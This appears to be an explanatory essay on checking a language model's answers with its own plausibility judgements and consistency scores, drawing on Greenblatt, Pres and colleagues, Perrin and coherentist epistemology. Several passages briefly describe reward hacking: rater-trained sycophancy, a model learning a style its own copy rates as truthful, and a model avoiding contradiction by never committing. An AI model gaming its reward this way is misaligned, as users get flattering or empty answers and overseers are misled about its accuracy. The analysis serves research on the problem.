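# Using a language model's own plausibility judgements to check its answers when no ground truth exists

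## The missing reward and the proposed substitute

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that might come next. It writes sentences, including answers to questions, by drawing one piece at a time from those probabilities. People can check some of these answers independently, for example by running code the model wrote or looking up the solution. Many questions have no such check. For these, several researchers have proposed that the model check its own answers by estimating how plausible they are and comparing them with its answers to other questions. This method needs no human labels, but a model that has a fact wrong may get the check wrong in the same way.

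### Imitation and reward

Training starts with imitation. Engineers collect a very large body of text, give the program a passage without its continuation, and adjust the program's internal numbers (its parameters) so that the real continuation becomes slightly more probable. Many repetitions produce a base model, which predicts text but has not been trained to follow instructions or earn reward. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller, chosen collection, such as questions paired with good answers. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write the objective as the sum of log p(y | x) over every input x and recorded output y in the data, where p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to y after x. Training raises this sum, which does not measure whether y is true, so if a popular myth fills the training text, a model that imitates the text well gives the myth a high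 probability.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, usually several, and something outside the model gives each one a numerical score, called the reward. The training algorithm then makes highly rewarded answers more probable and poorly rewarded ones less probable. Training maximises the average of REWARD(x, ŷ), where ŷ is an answer the model has just produced for the input x. Nobody needs to have written ŷ beforehand, so the method can find answers that are not in the training text. However, it needs a way to score answers, and the model learns to produce whatever scores well.

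Programming has a good way to check answers in the unit test, a short piece of code that runs a program on a known input and compares the result with the correct output. In Patel's interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, Shulman, a researcher who was advising the funder Open Philanthropy at the time, described AI systems that write large numbers of tests and then try to write programs that pass them. The interpreter, the software that executes the code, supplies the training signal. His other example was AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learned Go by playing against itself, without human games. Its training signal came from the rules of Go, which determine who won.

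Human raters can stand in where no such mechanism exists, but they make mistakes. Shulman's example for Patel was the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a game show with three doors. Switching doors wins two times in three, but most people feel sure that it makes no difference, and a rater who shares that intuition gives the correct answer a low mark. The same happens when raters dislike hearing the truth about their religion or politics. Training on such marks rewards the model for telling people what they want to hear and trains out a disposition to be honest in cases where honesty loses points. This is a form of reward hacking, in which the reward goes up but what it was meant to measure does not.

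### Questions that nothing marks

Anyone who waits long enough can score a forecast of whether a particular company will fail, and a developer can also train on old cases whose outcomes are already known. Neither method works for counterfactual questions, because they concern events that never happened. In *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI (Part 2)* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024), Shulman argued that challenge trials, which deliberately expose vaccinated volunteers to a virus, could have brought the COVID-19 vaccines into use months earlier. He may well be right, but nobody can observe how 2020 would have gone with those trials.

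Mathematics is harder to check automatically than its reputation suggests. A computer can check a proof once someone has translated every step into a formal language, but mathematicians write most proofs in ordinary prose, which only a reader with enough time and expertise can check. A model can produce pages of such argument in minutes.

Many questions of judgement also have no answer key. The examples Shulman gave Wiblin included history, philosophy, foreign affairs, the intentions of other governments and the political effects of a legal manoeuvre. In one of his cases, which legislators now face in practice, someone deciding how to regulate OpenAI consults ChatGPT, and it recommends a rule that favours OpenAI. The advice could be sound, but the person has nothing to check it against. Asking human raters doesn't solve the problem, because they don't have the answers either.

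Shulman told Wiblin that many such questions have a factual answer that is difficult or expensive to obtain. He pointed out that people differ in how well they do on them. Some forecast better than others, and in many domains there are real experts even when a politician or a voter cannot tell who they are. This argument is strong for forecasting, because forecasts can eventually be checked against events. It is weaker for philosophy, because judging that one philosopher does better than another requires already having a way to grade philosophy.

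### The loop

The proposed substitute for the marker is a loop in which the model answers a question and then answers related questions that constrain its first answer, such as questions about its negation or about something that follows from it. For each answer, the model gives a plausibility judgement, either a probability or a verdict of right or wrong. A simple calculation turns the results into a consistency score, which measures how well the original answer fits the others. The score can be used to select the best of several candidate answers, which leaves the model unchanged, or to train the model further, either as a reward or to choose pseudo-labels, which are the model's own answers treated as correct.

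Suppose a weak model answers the question "What is the capital of Turkey?" with "Istanbul" on its first try and "Ankara" on its second. When asked how plausible each answer is, it gives 55 per cent for "Istanbul" and 80 per cent for "Ankara". These figures add up to 135 per cent, so they cannot both be right if Turkey has only one capital, and one can see this without knowing which city it is.

Suppose the model is then asked which city the Turkish parliament sits in. It answers "Ankara" and gives that answer a plausibility of 95 per cent. Asked whether Turkey's capital lies on the Bosphorus, the strait that runs through Istanbul, it wrongly answers "yes", at 60 per cent. The first answer supports "Ankara" as the capital and the second supports "Istanbul", so a plain count gives a tie. If each answer is weighted by its plausibility, "Ankara" wins by 95 to 60. A developer can print "Ankara"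 to improve only this reply, or train the model on it as a pseudo-label, hoping that the model will give that answer at once next time and might also stop making the mistake about the Bosphorus.

The choice of related questions matters a lot. "Is Istanbul the largest city in Turkey?" would have been useless, because the answer is yes whichever city is the capital. The question about parliament is useful but not conclusive. For the Netherlands, the same question would count against the right answer, since the capital is Amsterdam but parliament sits in The Hague. And if the model had learned from text that put Turkey's parliament, ministries and embassies all in Istanbul, all its answers would have agreed and "Istanbul" would have received an excellent score. The loop would not catch this shared error, a mistake that affects several answers at once, because no step checks the answers against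 an outside source.

### Where the proposal comes from

The idea has no apparent single origin. *Naive self-supervised approaches to truthful AI* (ryan_greenblatt, 2021), a forum post of 23 October 2021, describes an early and very plain version, intended to make a model such as GPT-3 more truthful. It builds on TruthfulQA, a set of questions for measuring whether a model answers truthfully. Evaluators of TruthfulQA used GPT-judge, a model they had fine-tuned to label answers as true or false. Greenblatt proposed dropping the fine-tuning and using the judge for training as well as evaluation. The model answers a question, a second copy of the same model labels the answer as truthful or not, and training makes answers labelled truthful more frequent. The scheme needs a supply of questions but no human labels.

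Greenblatt called the method extremely naive and expected little from it. His main concern was that the model would probably learn a style that its own copy rated as more truthful, and he could not tell how much actual truthfulness would improve. He also doubted that any gain would extend beyond the training questions. He suggested a sensible way to check this, which is to train one model on TruthfulQA questions and another on unrelated questions, then measure how much more the first improves on TruthfulQA. If only the first improves, the method has taught it about those questions but not much about telling the truth. Greenblatt planned some quick experiments, but the post contains no results.

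Greenblatt's extensions come closer to the full loop. In one, a program finds relevant passages in a source such as Wikipedia and gives them to the judge, which then learns to reach the same verdict without them. This partly restores an external marker, because the evidence comes from outside the model. In another, the model answers each question twice, first after a prompt full of bad examples (questions answered as a conspiracy theorist would answer them) and then after a prompt full of truthful ones. Training then pulls the first answer towards the second. The last extension adds a model that writes the questions and is rewarded in training for finding inconsistency among the other components. This is a search for related questions that are revealing, though Greenblatt describes it in only two sentences.

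In the comments under the post, one reader said that reinforcement learning was unnecessary because the model could simply be fine-tuned on the answers the judge had accepted. In an exchange about applying the constraint while training a model from scratch, one participant expected a small pool of questions to lead to overfitting, where a model does well on its training questions and poorly on others. Another had heard of similar experiments that helped, most of them unpublished, and could cite none. This is hearsay, but it is a reason not to credit the idea to whoever posted it first. Greenblatt himself asked whether anyone knew of earlier attempts.

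Shulman's remarks are part of a larger argument about what cheap machine labour makes possible. He told Patel that developers would make up for a model's weaknesses by calling it many times, for example by generating several responses and taking a majority vote, which improves performance on some tasks. Patel brought up Anthropic's work on Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises its own response, writes a more helpful one and trains on it. The Dwarkesh Podcast released the second half of the conversation, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, on 26 June 2023.

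In a written reply to a critic of the interview, Shulman went further. He expected AI to make the processes by which science and prediction markets correct themselves much cheaper, and to extend them to every sort of question, including philosophy, using consistency, cross-examination, test sets and forecasting. Test sets and forecasting need ground truth, in the form of an answer key or an eventual outcome, but consistency and cross-examination do not. The critic answered that the idea still lacked a detailed write-up, and doubted that methods suited to science would suit philosophy equally well. The first complaint was fair, because a list of tools does not specify how to compute a score or what to do when the tools give conflicting results.

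### Consistency as a training objective

Pres and colleagues, at MIT and the company Goodfire, gave the most general statement of the idea in a March 2026 preprint. They argue that imitation and reinforcement learning are both limited by scoring one answer at a time. In their opening example, one user asks the model to confirm that the flavouring monosodium glutamate (MSG) is harmful, and the model agrees and warns against eating too much. Another user asks it to confirm that MSG is safe, and the model agrees again and calls it totally safe. Each reply can earn a high reward, and only someone who compares the two can see that the model followed the user rather than the evidence.

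Pres and colleagues propose scoring answers in groups. For two related inputs x₁ and x₂ and the model's answers y₁ and y₂, a consistency function φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂) is 0 if the answers fit together and −1 if they do not. Training aims to maximize its average. The definition extends to any number of inputs. To build a particular φ, one chooses a relation R between inputs and a relation S between outputs, and requires S to hold whenever R does. In the MSG case, R holds when two questions have the same meaning and differ only in the opinion the user reveals, and S holds when the answers have the same meaning. Pres and colleagues call the property that φ measures self-consistency, a term also used more narrowly for sampling several answers to the same question and taking the most frequent one.

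A developer can use φ as a hard constraint, allowing only models whose average φ is exactly 0. A more practical option is to add λ times the average φ to the ordinary training objective, where λ sets how much weight consistency gets relative to the rest of the objective. A third option is to find the consistent way of answering closest to the model's current behaviour and move the model towards it.

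The second worked example in the paper shows that a small error in defining R and S can make a consistency function penalise correct answers. Suppose that a model has learned the statement "Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan". It should then reject statements that contradict this one, such as the claim that the Meiji era fell in Japan's feudal period. Pres and colleagues therefore let R mean that two statements contradict each other and S that the two verdicts do. But contradictory statements can both be false, and these two are, since other emperors followed Meiji and his era was not feudal. A well-informed model would answer "false" twice and score −1, while a model that accepted either falsehood and rejected the other would score a perfect 0. This is easy to fix by penalising the model only when it accepts both statements.

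The framework also covers a model's statements about its own answers. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model grades an answer and training raises the probability of that answer in proportion to the grade. When the model grades its own answers, this is nearly the same as Greenblatt's scheme. Pres and colleagues add that the method depends on good answers being easier to verify than to produce. Calibration fits the framework less well. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70 per cent of the answers it gives a 70 per cent chance of being right are right, so training for calibration requires knowing which answers were right. The paper concedes that this information has to come from outside the model. The loop therefore cannot measure, on its own, the accuracy of the plausibility judgements it relies on.

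An obvious objection is that this only moves the problem from writing a good reward to writing a good φ. Pres and colleagues reply that noticing a conflict between two answers is much easier than producing the right answer, so a language model can judge consistency and also write the related questions. This is plainly true for the MSG replies, but less clear for two long arguments in law or economics, where seeing that they conflict may take as much understanding as settling the question. A judge that misses the conflict gives the answers a full score. Pres and colleagues also acknowledge that a model can score well with useless answers, because a model too cautious to commit itself never contradicts itself. They therefore suggest combining consistency with ordinary training for helpfulness, or applying it afterwards with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. They say it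 is still an open empirical question whether consistency makes a model less flexible on other tasks.

The paper does not claim to have invented self-training, and it lists related work that includes self-critique, debate between copies of a model, and research on self-bootstrapping from 2013. It adds a common form for these methods, which makes it easier to see that they draw on different evidence. Greenblatt's judge assesses a single answer. The vote that Shulman described measures agreement among repeated answers to the same question. The MSG pair and the questions about Ankara test agreement between answers to related questions. If a model makes the same mistake every time, that mistake will win the vote, and a judge that is a copy of the model will probably accept it, but a well-chosen related question has at least some chance of exposing it.

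## Why agreement between separate answers can be evidence of truth

Scientists often have to judge a claim that they cannot check directly, and one way is to see whether separate lines of evidence support the same conclusion. William Whewell (1794–1866), an English polymath, called this consilience. *Hypothesis and Consilience in the Nineteenth Century* (Coko, 2023) sets out his sense of the word in detail. For Whewell, a hypothesis achieves consilience when it was framed to explain one class of facts and then, without adjustment, explains facts of a different kind. His favourite case was Newton's law of gravitation, which explained both Kepler's rule linking the planets' distances from the sun to how long they take to orbit it and why the orbits are ellipses, although nobody had seen a connection between the two. Whewell compared this to two cryptographers who work on different messages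 and independently arrive at the same key.

Whewell believed that no false hypothesis could pass this test. His contemporary John Stuart Mill disagreed, pointing out that someone could compose an inscription with a double meaning, so that a mistaken reading fits every letter. Evidence that fits one hypothesis does not rule out another that fits equally well. Newton's theory also counts against Whewell's claim, since physicists no longer regard it as strictly true. Coko suspects that Whewell's certainty ultimately rested on a belief that God had planted in human minds the ideas by which he made the world. Without that guarantee, consilience is only evidence, though it can be very good evidence. Newton's theory, though false, predicts the motions of most planets extremely well.

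### Perrin's thirteen routes to one number

The standard modern example is the work of the French physicist Jean Perrin (1870–1942) on Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a gram-mole of a substance (for oxygen, 32 grams), which is about 6.02 × 10²³. At the time, some scientists still doubted that molecules existed. Coko recounts in *Jean Perrin and the Philosophers’ Stories* that Perrin's argument against them drew on thirteen different experimental procedures for finding the number. Three were his own, and all three used Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny grains in a liquid.

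For one of his three methods, Perrin measured how grains of gamboge, a yellow resin, thin out with height in a liquid. Oxygen in the atmosphere falls to half its concentration about five kilometres up. If the grains fall to half theirs over a distance a billion times smaller, about five thousandths of a millimetre, then each grain must in effect be a billion times heavier than an oxygen molecule, as the biographical entry *Jean Baptiste Perrin* explains. The weight of a grain, after allowing for the buoyancy of the liquid, therefore gives the weight of an oxygen molecule, and from that the number of molecules in 32 grams of oxygen. Perrin's other two methods used the average distance grains wander in a given time and the average angle through which they turn.

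All three calculations depend on the size of the resin grains, so a mistake about the size would have made all of them wrong, though by different amounts. Their agreement was therefore weaker evidence than it seemed. Max Planck had calculated the same number from the radiation that hot bodies give off, a method that doesn't involve the grains. Einstein noticed that Planck's value differed from Perrin's, suspected that Perrin had the wrong grain size, and asked him to do more experiments to check.

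The agreement between the methods was persuasive because they would have gone wrong in different ways. An error in measuring a grain would not affect a calculation from radiation. There were also too many possible values for two faulty methods to be likely to agree by luck. Philosophers often stop at this argument. *Towards a Mutually Beneficial Integration of History and Philosophy of Science* calls it the "blunt rationale" and states that thirteen independent procedures would be very unlikely to point to one value if there were no molecules. Numbers make it easier to see how much this argument depends on the procedures being independent.

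### What an agreement is worth

Suppose a question has ten possible answers and two routes to an answer, A and B. Each route is right 60 per cent of the time, and when it is wrong, it is equally likely to give any of the nine wrong answers.

If the routes are independent, both are right in 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of cases. Both are wrong in 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 of cases, but they give the same wrong answer in only one ninth of those, or about 0.018 of all cases. So they agree in about 0.378 of cases. When they agree, the answer is right about 95 per cent of the time (0.36 ÷ 0.378), compared with 60 per cent for either route alone.

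Suppose that B repeats A's answer 30 per cent of the time. In those cases the two always agree, and they are right as often as A alone. Overall, they agree on the right answer in 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.36 = 0.432 of cases, and on a wrong one in 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.018, or about 0.132. The agreed answer is now right in 0.432 ÷ 0.564 of cases, about 77 per cent. If B always repeats A, this falls to 60 per cent, the same as A alone. Repeating A's answer 30 per cent of the time also raises the rate of agreement from 38 per cent of cases to 56, so someone who only counted agreements would think the answers had become more reliable.

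The even spread of wrong answers matters just as much. If both routes make the same common mistake whenever they are wrong, 0.16 replaces 0.018 in the first calculation and the figure drops from 95 to 69 per cent, even though neither route copies the other. Shulman's Monty Hall puzzle is an example, because people who have never met make the same mistake about the doors. A yes-or-no question also gives 69 per cent, because it has only one wrong answer.

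### What philosophers have proved

Philosophers reached the same calculation while asking whether beliefs can justify one another simply by fitting together. Erik Olsson, who proved several of the main results, reviews the debate in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*. It starts from a passage that C. I. Lewis published in 1946 about unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Any one report may be weak evidence, but a false witness could have told any of a huge number of stories, so several are very unlikely to tell the same one by chance. Lewis added that each report must have some credibility of its own, however slight.

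Laurence BonJour (1985) thought that this last condition was unnecessary and that independence would do. Michael Huemer in 1997 and Olsson in 2002 argued that he was wrong. Let A be the claim, and let E₁ and E₂ be two witnesses' reports that A is true. Independence here means that once one knows whether A is true, hearing one report tells one nothing more about whether the other will come:

P(E₂ | E₁, A) = P(E₂ | A) and P(E₂ | E₁, not-A) = P(E₂ | not-A).

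A report has no credibility of its own if P(A | E₁) = P(A), meaning that hearing it leaves the probability of A unchanged. Under these conditions, two such reports together also leave it unchanged, so P(A | E₁, E₂) = P(A). This is because a report with no credibility is just as likely to assert A when A is false as when it is true, and so is a pair of them. Agreement can therefore strengthen credibility that the reports already have, but it cannot create any. In the ten-answer example, routes that guess are right 10 per cent of the time. They agree on the right answer with probability 0.01 and on the same wrong answer with probability 0.81 ÷ 9 = 0.09, so an agreed answer is also right 10 per cent of the time. If each route is right 20 per cent of the time, an agreed answer is right 36 per cent of the time.

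William Roche defended BonJour in *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*, suggesting that BonJour used "a report without credibility" to mean one that leaves the probability of A at 50 per cent, rather than one that leaves it unchanged. The proof doesn't apply to that version. But a witness who raises the probability of one of ten equally likely answers from 10 to 50 per cent has supplied a good deal of evidence, so the justification doesn't come from nothing. Huemer later doubted his own argument and proposed different definitions of independence and of missing credibility. These definitions are compatible with BonJour's claim, but he did not show that they imply it.

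Even when every source is independent and somewhat credible, claims that fit together better may or may not be more likely to be true. Investigating this requires a measure of coherence, which philosophers define as how far the claims in a set support one another. Joint probability, the probability that all the claims are true, is a poor measure of coherence. If two witnesses both say the culprit was John, they agree completely. If one says it was John or James and the other says it was John or Mary, they agree less, yet in both cases the joint probability is just the probability that it was John. For two claims A and B, Tomoji Shogenji proposed dividing P(A and B) by P(A) × P(B), which gives a high score to agreement on something specific and improbable. Another measure divides P(A and B) by P(A or B) and gives every case of complete agreement the same score.

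In 2003 Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved that no such measure can always rank sets by how likely they are to be true, and Olsson published a related theorem in 2005. To see the difficulty, suppose two witnesses name the same suspect. Each witness either knows who did it or picks a suspect at random, and every suspect is initially equally likely to be guilty. The table gives the probability that the witnesses named the right person.

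| Chance that each witness knows | Two suspects | Ten suspects |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 60 per cent | 33 per cent |
| 60 per cent | 94 per cent | 97 per cent |

Shogenji's measure gives 2 when there are two suspects and 10 when there are ten, so it ranks the ten-suspect agreement higher. That ranking is right if the witnesses are fairly well informed and wrong if they are mostly guessing. A measure that ranked the cases the other way round would be wrong for well-informed witnesses. Olsson's proof uses this kind of reversal to show that any measure that distinguishes between such cases at all is wrong at some level of reliability. The example changes the initial probability of guilt as well as the degree of fit, but Bovens and Hartmann hold that probability fixed and still find pairs of sets, each with three claims, whose order flips as the witnesses become more reliable.

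These results matter less in practice than they seem to. In computer simulations, Staffan Angere found that for almost all the established coherence measures, the more coherent set is usually also the more probable one. A developer can therefore reasonably expect a consistency score to be informative on average. But a developer who sees a score of 0.9 on a tax law question and 0.7 on a chemistry question can't conclude that the tax answer is more likely to be correct without also knowing how reliable the model is in each field.

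A further question may also reconcile two answers that seem to conflict. Suppose Jane reports that Tweety is a bird and Carl reports that Tweety cannot fly. One might suspect that one of them is mistaken, until Rick reports that Tweety is a penguin. Peter Klein and Ted Warfield used a case with this structure to argue that coherence does not lead to truth, because adding a claim can make a set more coherent but can never make it more probable. Bovens and Olsson replied that one should compare the probabilities of the two sets given the reports that support each, and the larger set has Rick's report as additional evidence. They gave an example in which the larger, more coherent set is more probable when compared this way.

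### What removing a contradiction gains

If a model's answers contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong. When the answers are probabilities, the contradiction can also be repaired. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, call a list of probabilities coherent if a single probability distribution could produce all of them. They describe a theorem by Predd and colleagues that replacing an incoherent list with the nearest coherent one improves its forecasting score, whatever turns out to be true.

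The usual penalty, the Brier score, squares the distance between each probability and the truth (1 for a true answer, 0 for a false one) and adds up the results. For the model that gave "Istanbul" 55 per cent and "Ankara" 80 per cent as the capital of Turkey, the nearest coherent figures by this measure are 37.5 and 62.5 per cent. Using them lowers the penalty from 0.34 to 0.28 if the capital is Ankara, and would lower it from 0.84 to 0.78 if it were Istanbul. The gain is small either way, and it would have been just as large if the model had given the 80 per cent to Istanbul and the coherent figures had favoured the wrong city.

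### Fitting principles to cases

Moral and political philosophers cannot settle their questions by measurement, so they rely more than physicists do on whether their beliefs fit together. John Rawls described their procedure in 1971 and called it reflective equilibrium. A philosopher starts with general principles and judgements about particular cases, looks for conflicts between them, and revises whichever seems less secure until they fit. For example, someone may believe that lying is always wrong but also feel sure that it would be right to lie to a murderer who asks where a friend is hiding. She can add an exception to the principle or give up her judgement about the murderer. If she adds the exception, she has to check what it implies about lying to a thief or a tax inspector.

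In reflective equilibrium, general principles and particular judgements can each be revised to fit the other, which is both an attraction of the method and the usual complaint about it. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) connect it with methods that improve a language model's answers without outside feedback by making them as jointly probable as possible. They note a philosophical dispute that applies to both. Some philosophers want each belief to rest on beliefs already in place, while others let beliefs support one another, which critics regard as circular. It is also unclear when different people who follow the procedure will reach the same equilibrium. Two people who start from different convictions could each reach a consistent position and still disagree about euthanasia. Philosophers make the same objection to coherence theories in general,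 because any coherent system of beliefs could be contradicted by another that is equally coherent. On Lewis's view, the starting judgements need some credibility of their own, because revising them until they fit will not supply it if they have none.

### Should a language model's answers cohere at all?

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue that a base language model is neither rational nor irrational, because the demand for coherence doesn't apply to it. People ought to have consistent beliefs because they are trying to represent a world that contains no contradictions. A base model's task is only to imitate text, and that text constantly contradicts itself, so a model that imitates it faithfully will contradict itself too. It may give a claim and its negation a probability above 50 per cent each while doing what its developers trained it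 to do.

They think further training can change this. If developers train a model to be truthful, for instance by rewarding true answers, truth becomes part of what its internal states are for, and contradictions count as faults. They acknowledge the objection that human raters reward what they believe to be true, even when they are wrong. The objection has some force, since some raters misjudge the Monty Hall puzzle, but it doesn't defeat the argument, because people also learn a great deal from teachers who are sometimes wrong.

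The dispute is hard to settle by experiment. When a truthfulness-trained model contradicts itself, it may be failing to be consistent or accurately imitating its training text, and we can't tell which from its behaviour. Hofweber and colleagues therefore propose training models from scratch on partly artificial text whose contradictions they control. In their early work of this kind, a model's probabilities varied with the amount of contradiction in its training text. They read this mainly as a sign that norms of rationality have some effect on models, although imitation alone should produce the same result.

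Whether a model is obliged to avoid contradictions matters little for checking answers. A developer who wants true answers has reason to remove contradictions either way, and the gain in the Turkish example is the same. The argument about imitation still matters, because if a base model reproduces the disagreements in its training text, its answers to different questions may reflect different authors, which would make their agreement more informative.

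### One body of text

When Einstein doubted the size given for Perrin's grains, he could ask for another experiment. A model checking its own answers can't do anything comparable. It can produce a thousand more, but they all come from the same parameters, which training fixed using one collection of text. Hofweber and colleagues point out that people get evidence by perceiving the world or learning from others, and doubt that a language model on its own has any equivalent. A model that searches the web or runs an experiment does take in new information, but then part of the checking happens outside the model. According to Qiu and colleagues, the supervision comes from what the model has already learned, and improvement without feedback works when the trained model is already a good approximation to the process that generates correct answers.

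Separate methods in science are not perfectly independent either, though they share less than a model's answers do. Perrin's three methods used the same grains, and physicists share textbooks and instruments. It is therefore useful to ask how much two of a model's answers have in common. Asking the same question repeatedly, as in majority voting, changes very little between attempts.

Asking different questions may give better evidence, because the answers may draw on different parts of the training text. A model could have learned the capital of Turkey from lists of capitals and quiz questions, and the seat of its parliament from news reports about votes. The reporters did not consult those lists, and someone writing from the parliament building is unlikely to get the city wrong. If the model's two answers come from these separate sources, their agreement resembles that of two witnesses,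 even though one model gave both. This is only a possibility so far, and it depends on several assumptions.

For agreement to be evidence of truth, the passages behind the answers must have separate origins. A hundred web pages that copy a figure from one encyclopaedia count as one source, and the extra copies make the model more confident without adding evidence. The writers must also not share a misconception, since they would then agree even if they worked independently. Finally, the model must answer the new question from the passages that bear on it. A model that wrongly treats Istanbul as Turkey's capital might place the parliament there simply because parliaments usually sit in capitals, in which case the second answer only repeats the error in the first. This is more likely if the model can see its earlier answer when it writes the next one.

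A developer can roughly check how far these conditions hold by using questions with known answers. With ten possible answers, two independent routes that are each right 60 per cent of the time should agree on the same wrong answer in about 1.8 per cent of cases. If the actual figure is 13 per cent, the errors overlap as much as if one route repeated the other 30 per cent of the time, and an agreed answer is about 77 per cent likely to be right, rather than 95. Popular misconceptions would also raise the figure. The test can't distinguish them from repetition, but it doesn't need to in order to estimate how reliable agreement is. A bigger difficulty is that the developer has to assume a similar overlap on questions that nobody can mark. This seems risky for history or foreign policy, where many of the available texts repeat a few influential accounts.

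## Asking the model how plausible a single answer is

Agreement cannot make an answer credible, so the loop depends on how well the model judges each answer on its own. A developer can get this judgement from the probability the model assigns to the answer's words, the probability it assigns to "yes" when asked whether the answer is correct, a confidence it states, or a written critique that ends in a grade. These methods can give quite different scores to the same answer.

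### Getting a score

The cheapest score needs no extra question. A model writes an answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each one a probability. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer y to the question x:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The probability a model assigns to an answer is the probability that it will write exactly those words, which can be low even when the answer is certainly right. Each extra token lowers this probability by multiplying it by a number below 1. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35, and twenty give 0.12. Averaging over the tokens removes most of this effect but favours answers padded with predictable words. The model also divides its probability between different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". In *How Can We Know When Language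 Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) tested whether such probabilities matched the accuracy of three early models, T5, BART and GPT-2. The probabilities did not match, although fine-tuning and other adjustments helped.

Asking the model a second question avoids the problem of competing phrasings. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed a model a question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and used the probability of "True" as the score, called P(True). This score no longer depends directly on the answer's length, but it does depend on how the developer words the true-or-false question, and a model may lean towards "True" whatever the answer is.

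Models also tend to give higher scores to answers they wrote themselves. They don't need to recognise their own writing to do this, and in this experiment they had no way to tell it from anyone else's. A model writes what it finds probable, so most of its mistakes look plausible to it.

A developer can also ask the model for a number, such as a percentage or a score from 1 to 10. This works even when the company that runs the model does not reveal its probabilities. But the model has learned to write these numbers as it learned to write other text, and the scores bunch together. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that 10 out of 10 was the most common score for every model it checked. If the probabilities are available, a developer can multiply each possible score by its probability and add the results. Two answers that would both have scored 10 might then get 8.6 and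 9.4, so the developer can at least rank them.

Having the model write a critique before it grades the answer takes the most compute of these options. In an Alignment Forum dialogue that he described as quick takes, the AI researcher Owain Evans gave a reason to expect this to help. He suspects that a model answering immediately usually hasn't weighed the evidence, and instead draws on the answers people gave in its training text, giving more weight to relevant passages and to sources that resemble truthful ones. When the model reasons in writing first, the reasoning is more likely to determine the verdict. If he is right, an instant plausibility judgement roughly reflects the prevailing view in the training text, which can be very accurate but fails where most writers were wrong. A written critique can go beyond that view, though it can also be a justification for a verdict the model would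 have given anyway.

Song and colleagues compared several of these scores on school mathematics. Selecting answers by written critique improved accuracy for all the medium-sized and large models, while selecting them by the probability of "Correct" sometimes reduced it. But for one small model, Qwen-2 1.5B, selecting by probability raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for selecting by a critique with a score. Keeping only the answers that passed both raised it by 7.7 points. The scores were only weakly correlated, so they detected partly different mistakes, even though they all came from one model.

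### Calibration

A developer can treat a score of 0.8 as an 80 per cent chance of being right only if the scores are calibrated. To test calibration, Kadavath and colleagues sorted a model's predictions by confidence into ten groups of equal size. In each group they compared the average confidence with the share of predictions that were right, and then averaged the ten differences. A group with an average confidence of 80 per cent and an accuracy of 70 per cent has a difference of 10 percentage points.

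Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, but only when it saw all the options labelled with letters and answered with a letter. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration noticeably worse. Calibration improved with model size and with a few worked examples in the prompt. P(True) was also well calibrated with examples, but less so without them. It improved when the model first saw several of its own attempts at the question, perhaps because a wrong answer looks less convincing beside the alternatives.

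A well-calibrated score can still be useless for choosing between answers. A model that gets 60 per cent of a test right and gives every answer a plausibility of 60 per cent is perfectly calibrated, but its right and wrong answers all get the same score. A better measure for this purpose is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 50 per cent for a useless score. Kadavath and colleagues found that adding examples to the prompt improved calibration much more than it improved the ranking of right answers above wrong ones. The loop needs good ranking to select an answer and good calibration to weigh answers to different questions against each other, as in the Turkish example.

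Further training of a base model can make it less well calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback at first looked miscalibrated. Changing the temperature, a number that makes all of a model's probabilities more extreme or more moderate, corrected most of the error on several tests. This suggests that the training had exaggerated the models' confidence without destroying the information in it. But changing the temperature does not reorder P(True) scores, so it cannot help to pick the better answer. Choosing the right temperature also requires some questions with known answers.

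They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. A model trained to do this on trivia could partly distinguish the mathematics and programming questions it could answer from those it couldn't, but its probabilities there were poorly calibrated. A developer who calibrates a model on questions with known answers therefore can't assume that a score of 80 per cent means the same thing in philosophy, where there is no answer key.

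These models are now old. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) tested newer ones, from the GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 families, by asking for yes-or-no verdicts rather than probabilities. The models had to accept correct statements and reject false ones about share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. Letting them reason for longer hardly changed their overall accuracy, but it made the GPT 5.4 models more likely to say yes to both true and false statements, and the Gemini 3 models more even-handed. Smaller versions, which developers train to imitate a larger model, kept more of the ability to accept true statements than of the ability to reject false ones. The smallest GPT 5.4 model usually declined to answer the harder questions, probably because its developers had trained it to, but it did not show the same caution when judging answers. Developers therefore can't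 assume that a model that is cautious about answering will also be cautious in its verdicts.

### When judging is easier than producing

Checking a finished jigsaw is much faster than assembling one. If a model is similarly better at judging answers than at producing them, it can improve its answers by discarding the ones it judges to be bad. Researchers call this difference the generation–verification gap. They measure it in several ways, and one of the obvious ways is misleading.

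Pang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Self-improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation without External Supervision*, asked three models to write sentences using given sets of words, such as "dog", "frisbee", "catch" and "throw", and had people mark the sentences. They then asked each model whether its sentences had used the words correctly. The smallest model wrote acceptable sentences 27 per cent of the time and judged its sentences correctly 42 per cent of the time, which the paper presents as evidence that judging is easier than writing. But a judge that rejected every sentence would have been right 73 per cent of the time. The middle model scored 39 per cent for writing and 54 for judging, when rejecting everything would have scored 61. Only the largest model, with 60 per cent for writing and 66 for judging, beat a judge that always gives the same verdict.

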